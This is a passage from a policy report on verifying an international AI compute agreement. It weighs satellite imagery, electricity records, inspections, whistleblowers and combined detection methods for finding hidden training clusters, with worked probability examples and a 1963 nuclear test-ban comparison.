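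The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) tested what an analyst could learn about two known sites. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Images from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

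The second site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. A new substation there was about the same size as one with a known capacity of 150 MW, so the analyst inferred that it could supply a similar amount. The local utility's plans supported this estimate. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

The Federation of American Scientists study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and warns that analysts may be unable to find even those without knowing where to look. Satellite images are most useful during construction, when a site changes from month to month. Satellites are therefore probably better for checking declared sites than for finding undeclared ones, unless the state is building a large new site. Thermal cameras might help with finished buildings. A commercial satellite launched in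 March 2026 can record heat in patches as small as 3.5 metres across, but the study did not test it.

### Electricity records

Electricity companies can sometimes detect much smaller clusters than satellites can. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s, the draft agreement's limit for an unregistered cluster, would use about 26 kW on average, including cooling. That is more than 20 American homes use.

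A training cluster's power use is also unusually steady, because it runs around the clock. Most businesses use much less power at night, so their average is only about half their peak. Parshall examined records for 796 buildings that used more than 50 kW on average, and only six typically averaged more than 90% of their monthly peak. A utility could list customers with such steady demand and have inspectors visit them.

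Utilities have already found illegal users of about this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia, Canada, were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power going into each part of the network with the amount its customers' meters recorded. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

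Parshall's assessment is much more optimistic than the ratings by Scher and colleagues, who do not count on electricity monitoring to find clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten are also doubtful, because millions of medium-sized businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s. The assessments differ partly because Parshall looks at the pattern of electricity use as well as the amount.

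Parshall also assumes that investigators can trust the meters. That is reasonable when a government is looking for illegal clusters at home, but not when the government itself is hiding the cluster, since it may control the electricity company. The analysis also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

Even with trustworthy meters, some small clusters would be hard to identify from electricity data. Parshall therefore calculates how many random inspections the United States would need each year to find at least part of a secret training run within two years. The table gives the results for a run spread over such clusters.

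| Size of the secret run | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33,000 a year | 40,000 | 53,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5,400 | 6,700 | 9,800 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 620 | 800 | 1,200 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more hidden hardware. For comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. About as many visits would probably be enough to find a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but could miss one of 10²⁵. Enforcing the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ would presumably require still more. These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the cluster.

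### Hidden rooms and suspicious sites

A state could also hide chips inside a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that these buildings have no hidden rooms. Inspectors could compare the layout with the plans, and the building's electricity use with what the declared chips need.

Suppose a site has registered 50,000 H100s. At full load, the computing equipment would use about 73 MW, and the whole site between 87 and 102 MW, depending on how efficient the cooling is. If the meter shows 120 MW, something else is using at least 18 MW, which is enough for nearly 9,000 more H100s. But a hidden room with 1,000 H100s would add only about 2 MW, and inspectors could easily mistake that for inefficient cooling. They would need separate meters on the cooling and the servers to notice it.

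For sites that are not on the register, inspectors would need the right to carry out challenge inspections, which are visits to a building because another government suspects it. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every site with especially high or unexplained power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, in case someone has secretly converted one into a data centre.

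*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all within a year or two. The same researchers estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 have more than 0.1 MW, and visiting all of those would require many more inspectors. Neither figure includes factories or other buildings that might hide a cluster.

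### Three inspections or seven

States have argued before about how many inspections of suspicious events to allow. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some events. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests.

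According to Daley, each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not the result of a scientific calculation. If, for example, there were 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a nuclear test, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of including it and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would improve those chances by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but nobody could work out from seismology what chance was acceptable.

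A compute agreement would raise the same dispute on a much larger scale. The 6,700 annual inspections in Parshall's table are nearly a thousand times as many as the United States asked for in 1963. Americans would presumably carry out most inspections in the United States, but China would want to check their work. A small quota of foreign inspections would be useful mainly if intelligence had already narrowed the search to a few buildings.

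Parshall also treats the detection target as largely a political decision, and suggests basing it on what a cheat stands to gain. A rational state would cheat if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from hiding a cluster equals the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a state from doing it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance has to be at least 90%. Governments would disagree about how large the gain and the penalty are. A state that expected a secret model to give it a lasting military advantage might accept almost any risk of detection.

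Daley warns that opponents of an agreement can exploit this kind of uncertainty. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban pointed to ways of concealing an explosion and assumed they would work well, while supporters stressed how difficult concealment would be. More inspections do not necessarily end the argument. If inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets, the inspected state restricts their access, which leaves more uncertainty and gives opponents a reason to demand still more inspections.

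To make such disputes harder to prolong, Daley suggests that both sides agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for. Independent teams could then repeat the tests and publish how uncertain the results are, even if the methods have to stay secret.

### People who know about a cluster

Building and running a data centre involves engineers, electricians, equipment suppliers and many others. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing some of them and encouraging anyone who knows of a hidden cluster to report it. They argue that even a closely guarded state project would involve many people. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also lists whistleblower protection as a way to verify what developers say about their work.

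An undeclared cluster is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each of them independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report that year is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If only 20 know, it is 18%. The true chance could be much lower, because a government would probably choose people it considered loyal and might threaten their families. Reports can also be false, and inspectors would have to check them without exposing the people who made them.

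Baker and colleagues point out that suppliers' documents and public statements could also reveal a site, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips. Governments can use spies and intercepted communications without waiting for an agreement. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute on their own. But an agency may be reluctant to share what it finds, because an accusation can reveal how it got the information.

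### Combining the methods

No single method has to be very reliable if several are looking for the same cluster. Suppose a state has hidden 10,000 H100s, and four methods have the following chances of finding them within a year: 50% for satellites, 40% for electricity records, 40% for suppliers' documents and 30% for whistleblowers. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the methods work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

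1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 87%

The methods would probably not be independent. A government that is good at hiding a building is likely to be good at controlling electricity records and choosing discreet staff as well. Suppose half of all hidden clusters are careless projects and half are well protected, with these chances of detection:

| Method | Careless project | Well-protected project | Average |
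|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Electricity records | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Suppliers' documents | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Whistleblowers | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| At least one method | 98% | 54% | 76% |

Each method is as good on average as before, but the overall chance of detection has fallen from 87% to 76%. For well-protected projects, which a rival would worry about most, it is only 54%. In the worst case, the other three methods fail whenever satellites do, and the overall chance is 50%, the same as for satellites alone.

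Searching for longer may not help much either, because a cluster that every method missed in the first year could easily escape again in the second for the same reasons. Inspectors' chance of finding a well-protected cluster would rise from 54% in one year to 79% in two only if each year's search were independent. Random inspections are valuable because they don't depend on anyone noticing something suspicious. If they had a 20% chance of reaching the right building each year, the chance of finding a well-protected cluster in the first year would rise from 54% to 63%.
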